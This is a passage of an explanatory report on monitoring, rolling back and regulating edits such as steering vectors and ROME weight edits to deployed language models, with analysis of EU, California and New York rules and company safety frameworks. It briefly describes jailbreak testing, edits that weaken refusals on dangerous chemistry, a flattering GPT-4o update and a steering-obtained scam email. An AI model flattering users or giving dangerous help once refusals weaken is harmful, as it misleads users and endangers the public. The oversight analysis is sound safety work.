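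| How the company looks for failures | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| Every failure is obvious, like a crash | 99.3% |
| A classifier catches 60% of them | 95% |
| Users report one in 20 | 22% |
| Staff read a random 1% of conversations | 5% |

The classifier looks best after a crash, but if it also flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, staff will have to sort three real failures from about 50 false alarms in 50,000 conversations. Finding failures also doesn't prove that the edit caused them. If the baseline fails the same way in one conversation out of 20,000, it has about an 11% chance of producing five or more such failures in 50,000 conversations.

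To detect harms that users won't report, such as successful jailbreaks, the company can send its own test requests to the live service every hour. It can repeat these requests as often as it needs, and it knows what a safe answer looks like.

### Rollback triggers and the night shift

The company should decide before release what will stop the rollout, because people under pressure find reasons to delay stopping it. These triggers for the JSON vector use invented numbers.

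| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| Valid JSON stays below 80% for an hour | Pause |
| Test jailbreaks succeed 3 points more often than on the control | Roll back |
| Any test request obtains help with a mass-casualty weapon | Roll back |
| Staff confirm two harmful answers of a new kind | Pause and investigate |
| The monitoring system stops reporting | Pause |

Monitoring more signals produces more false alarms. Ten signals checked hourly for three days make 720 checks, so a 1% false-alarm rate per check would produce about seven false alarms. Google suggests using perhaps no more than a dozen measurements and warns that operators may ignore or disable a noisy system.

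One person should be able to withdraw an edit, even though releasing it should take two. The on-call engineer needs the authority to restore an approved version without a manager's permission, and shouldn't be blamed if the alarm proves false. An automatic system can have the same authority, provided it can restore only approved versions. The exception is an edit that repairs a dangerous fault, because withdrawing it could bring the fault back. Its change record should say so at the top and name a safe alternative, such as an older model.

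Staff should rehearse withdrawing an edit. In a drill, they could release a harmless vector to a test group, withdraw it, and time how long every server takes to match the baseline's hashes and token scores again. Someone who didn't build the edit should run the drill, using only the change record. A drill would also show whether the company needs to keep the old version running on standby. Google notes that a standby version makes rollback as simple as redirecting traffic but takes twice the computing resources. That is expensive for a large model, though a company could keep the standby only during the rollout.

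### When a quick prompt fix makes sense

A company can change the system prompt to reduce harm while a slower rollback is under way, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This suits a fault that is common, easy to describe and already hurting users, such as flattery. If the edit is a steering vector that the company can switch off in minutes, it should do that instead.

A new instruction in the system prompt is a poor remedy for weakened refusals. The faulty vector still affects the answer, and an attacker can keep looking for wording that gets around the instruction. Customers who supply their own system prompts won't receive the fix.

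Adding a prompt instruction to counter the faulty edit is a new change, even if the instruction is only a few sentences long. In Google's experience, new code and configuration changes trigger most incidents. An instruction not to flatter users could make the model cold towards someone in distress, and nobody has tested it with the faulty edit. It should therefore go through the emergency route described in the last section. Once the rollback is complete, someone has to remove the instruction, or users will get the approved baseline with a prompt that nobody approved for it.

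## What do laws and company safety policies require when a model is modified?

Current rules mostly concern new models and large updates. The main laws and company frameworks have no separate rules for steering vectors or small weight edits. Whether an edit triggers a new assessment usually depends on words such as "substantially" and "materially", which the company has to interpret. An edit that corrected one fact would trigger almost no requirements. An edit that made a model more willing to help with weapons would probably trigger a reassessment, but the public might not hear of it for months.

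Three hypothetical edits help show when these requirements apply. Suppose a large developer sells its most capable model in Europe, California and New York, and trained it with enough computing power to exceed every legal threshold.

- The fact edit uses ROME to correct the name of a company's chief executive.
- The JSON vector makes the model answer in JSON, and tests suggest that it slightly weakens refusals.
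- The compliance vector is meant to stop the model turning down innocent chemistry questions. It works, but the share of dangerous chemistry requests that get a useful answer rises from 1% to 6%.

### The EU AI Act: products and models

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems, meaning finished products, and another for the general-purpose models inside them. The term "substantial modification" applies mainly to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It means a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A high-risk system changed in this way needs a new assessment. Planned changes are exempt, much as they are under the FDA's change control plans.

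That definition doesn't depend on the size of the edit. If a hiring tool used the JSON vector to write out its scores, and the vector made those scores less accurate, the edit could be substantial even though no weights had changed. The scope is limited, though, because an ordinary chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system. Most of the high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months, so a company needs to check the date for its own product.

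The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) cover companies that modify a model someone else built. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), such a company may take on a provider's duties if it makes a "significant change" to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One sign of a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. According to the law firm Freshfields, if the company can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

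No steering vector will come near that figure. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token. Suppose the model has a trillion weights, and an engineer builds the JSON vector by running 400 prompts of 100 tokens each, with and without the instruction to use JSON. That takes

800 × 100 × 2 × 10¹² = 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations.

A third of 10²⁵ is about 20 million times as much.

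It is less clear whether a modifier could become a provider without using more than a third of the original compute. WilmerHale calls the one-third test "indicative", which leaves room to argue that the compliance vector makes a significant change to systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ*, however, describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed that threshold. On that reading, a company could remove every refusal from another developer's model without becoming its provider. Even a modifier that did become a provider would have duties only for its own modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

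The one-third test doesn't apply to a developer editing its own model. Orrick explains that later development by the original provider, including fine-tuning, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. The provider's existing duties therefore continue, such as keeping the model's technical documentation, including its evaluation results, up to date.

### When the EU's Code of Practice calls for a new report

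Developers of the most capable models can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* restates the Code's rules on updating a Model Report, the document that records a model's risk assessment and safeguards. OpenAI will update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". The framework's examples are a material change in capabilities through further training, a new use or integration that materially increases risk, and a serious incident.

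The fact edit wouldn't undermine anything in such a report. The compliance vector probably would if the report relied on refusals to keep dangerous chemistry out of reach, but the developer could argue that the remaining risk had hardly changed if separate filters still blocked nearly all of the newly permitted answers. The JSON vector's effect on the report depends on which refusals it weakens and by how much. A small drop in refusals might matter if the requests were for nerve agents, but not if they were for insults.

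OpenAI also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It won't consider an update necessary if capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. The compliance vector adds no chemistry knowledge to the model, so a developer that looked only at capabilities could apply the first exemption and miss the vector at the six-month check. Developers have a separate duty to act when the risk justification fails, so the exemption shouldn't excuse a developer that already knows refusals have weakened.

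### California and New York

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The report covers basics such as release date, languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, uses almost the same trigger and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

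These laws cover frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. They set no such threshold for edits, so an edit of any size to a covered model could in principle make it "substantially modified".

Neither California's law nor the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines "substantially modified". Both require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to need a report, and the New York act requires this explanation to be "in detail". California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but the terms it must review do not include "substantially modified".

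The compliance vector could reasonably be judged either way. The weights, languages and intended uses are the same, so much of the old report would still be true. But the existing summary of the model's catastrophic risks would describe a safer model than the one in service, which defeats the purpose of publishing it. The fact edit almost certainly doesn't qualify, and the JSON vector probably doesn't unless testing shows a serious loss of refusals.

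OpenAI's framework also serves as its SB 53 framework, but it contains no test for whether a modification is substantial. The closest passage says that OpenAI may run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for SB 53. When announcing it, Anthropic also called for a federal law requiring developers to update system cards after substantial modifications. Anthropic revised the Fable 5 system card two days after launch, which shows that a developer can quickly document a change to a live safeguard.

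A smaller company that steers someone else's model is mostly outside both laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law doesn't treat companies as frontier developers if they only use, host or build applications on models that others developed. Much of the evidence on weakened refusals comes from open models that these companies could download and steer.

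### A difference between weights and vectors

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act requires them to do so within 72 hours. These incidents include unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. Both laws define a model weight as a parameter "adjusted through training" that helps turn inputs into outputs.

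Suppose an employee secretly changes a model so that it encourages self-harm, and a user is injured. If the employee used a rank-one edit, the incident clearly involves an unauthorised modification of the weights. A steering vector leaves the weights unchanged, so this part of the definition doesn't clearly apply. The laws also list loss of control of a model and harm from a catastrophic risk, but neither fits an injury to one user very well. Developers can use a formula to turn a steering vector into a permanent weight change, so the same behaviour could be reportable as a weight edit but not as a steering vector.

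The drafters were probably thinking of hackers and stolen weights, and the wording suits those cases. A company's own incident procedure can cover any unauthorised change to the served configuration, including a prompt change like the one someone made at xAI.

### What makes Anthropic reassess a model?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Its main tool is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's publicly deployed models, including edited ones, even if no one considers the edit important.

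Between reports, Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it deploys a model it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. None of the three edits meets that test, and the first Fable 5 safeguard, which was designed to make some answers worse, would not meet it either.

A less prominent but more useful rule covers the safeguards described in Anthropic's Risk Reports. Anthropic promises either to keep its practice in line with those descriptions or to track and report noteworthy changes. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. The reports cover security, deployment and alignment safeguards. The compliance vector would probably fall under this rule because it weakens the model's resistance to a threat named in the policy. The rule also covers temporary departures,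 so a vector used for only a week might still need to be reported.

The report's coverage date can be 30 days before publication, and the next report can come six months after publication. A change made just after the coverage date might therefore not appear in a report for about seven months.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and decide whether the assessment is adequate. The officer also approves relevant deployment decisions and decides how to interpret the policy, so the officer would presumably settle any dispute over whether an edit is "noteworthy". The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

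The rules change often. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions of the policy between February and May 2026, and version 3.4 followed in July. One of the four revised the approach to extra analyses of individual models. A change record should therefore state which version reviewers used to check the edit.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. It is unclear whether a heavily edited older model would count as new.

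### What makes OpenAI and Google DeepMind reassess a model?

OpenAI works with two frameworks. In the newer one, it explains how it meets legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) describes the older one, the Preparedness Framework, as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. *The Next Web* reported on the revision of the older framework in August 2026, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

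The older framework centers on capability thresholds, which do work for new models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, explains that Astra was the first model to reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing each stage. That finding triggered stronger safeguards. But a vector that made Astra less likely to refuse an attacker, without changing its skills, wouldn't move it across any capability threshold.

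The newer framework comes closer to covering such an edit. It says OpenAI may run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. These evaluations can lead to new safeguards or an updated Model Report. But the word "may" makes them optional, and the framework doesn't specify whether a model with a new steering vector counts as an "updated model".

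OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the risks are acceptable, and the board of OpenAI Ireland oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The framework refers to the Preparedness Framework for further detail on deployment decisions. It doesn't name anyone who decides whether a small edit needs a new review.

Two recent OpenAI documents propose safety measures tied closely to the stages of building a model. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. ROME and activation steering involve no such run. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers sandboxed research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. An edit to a model already released would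 skip the earlier stages unless the company sent the edited model back through them.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is also organised around dangerous capabilities, called Critical Capability Levels. The compliance vector raises the same difficulty there because it changes which requests the model refuses without adding to its knowledge.

### How the rules apply to the three edits

In the table, the hypothetical developer follows both companies' policies. In the row on the one-third test, another company makes the edits instead of the developer.

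| Rule | Fact edit | JSON vector | Compliance vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: substantial modification of a high-risk product | Unlikely | Yes, if unplanned and it affects compliance | Yes, if unplanned and it affects compliance |
| AI Act guidelines: one-third compute test | No | No | No on compute; unclear whether added systemic risk is enough |
| Code of Practice: Model Report update | No | Only if it materially weakens a relevant safeguard | Probably |
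| SB 53 and RAISE: substantially modified model | Almost certainly not | Probably not | Unclear |
| Anthropic: extra analysis of a more capable model | No | No | No |
| Anthropic: report of a changed safeguard | No | Only if the change is noteworthy | Probably |
| OpenAI: lighter evaluation | Optional | Optional | Optional, but hard to justify skipping |

### Do compute and capability triggers miss dangerous edits?

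Taken alone, the compute and capability tests miss the compliance vector. It uses millions of times less compute than the one-third test requires, and it adds no capability. Evaluators who want to measure the most a model can do also have good reason to test a version that doesn't refuse, so their result may not change when the released model is made to refuse less.

The law as a whole may still cover such edits. Compute and capability triggers were meant to work alongside general duties to keep risk assessments accurate, and those duties apply however small the edit. The Code's "materially undermined" rule covers a justification that fails for any reason. SB 53 and RAISE also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and require large developers to follow their own frameworks. In New York, a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to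 $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

The counter-argument is persuasive when the effect is known and serious. A developer that measured the rise from 1% to 6% on dangerous chemistry and did nothing would struggle to defend itself under the Code. If it then published a new statement that its safeguards were as strong as before, it could also break the state laws.

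The general duties are much weaker when nobody has measured the edit's effect. The duty to reassess applies only when a developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its risk assessment has failed, and a team that tests the JSON vector only for valid JSON will have none. Before release, only a reassessment would provide that evidence. Monitoring after release may provide some of it, and OpenAI's framework lists classifiers, human review and threat intelligence as methods. But monitoring can easily miss successful jailbreaks, and the edit is already in use by the time it finds any.

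These rules are also limited in scope. The California and New York laws and OpenAI's legal framework all set the threshold for catastrophic harm at around 50 deaths (the state laws also count serious injuries) or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The scam email that Korznikov and colleagues obtained by steering falls far below that threshold, and the flattering GPT-4o update probably did too. RAISE's own triggers aren't designed for such harms, but other laws may cover them, and RAISE expressly leaves duties under other laws in place.

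Small losses can also add up even if no single edit is substantial, and neither state law specifies which earlier version to compare the modified model with.

A stricter legal trigger, such as requiring a public report for every steering vector, might lead developers to release fewer safety repairs, or to publish so many reports that nobody reads them. It makes sense for the law to concentrate on severe harm and leave routine testing to companies, provided that they do it.

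SB 53 and RAISE already require large developers to explain what counts as a substantial modification, so a developer can close much of the gap in its own framework. It could define a model as substantially modified if tests can't rule out that its refusal rate on requests related to catastrophic risk has fallen by more than a fixed margin. The tests should compare the model with the version in the last published report, so that small losses from successive edits add up. The definition should apply equally to changes in weights, adapters, steering vectors and prompts, and the developer should run the tests before release. Under that rule, the fact edit would need no report, the compliance vector would need one, and the JSON vector would need one only if its test results met the definition.
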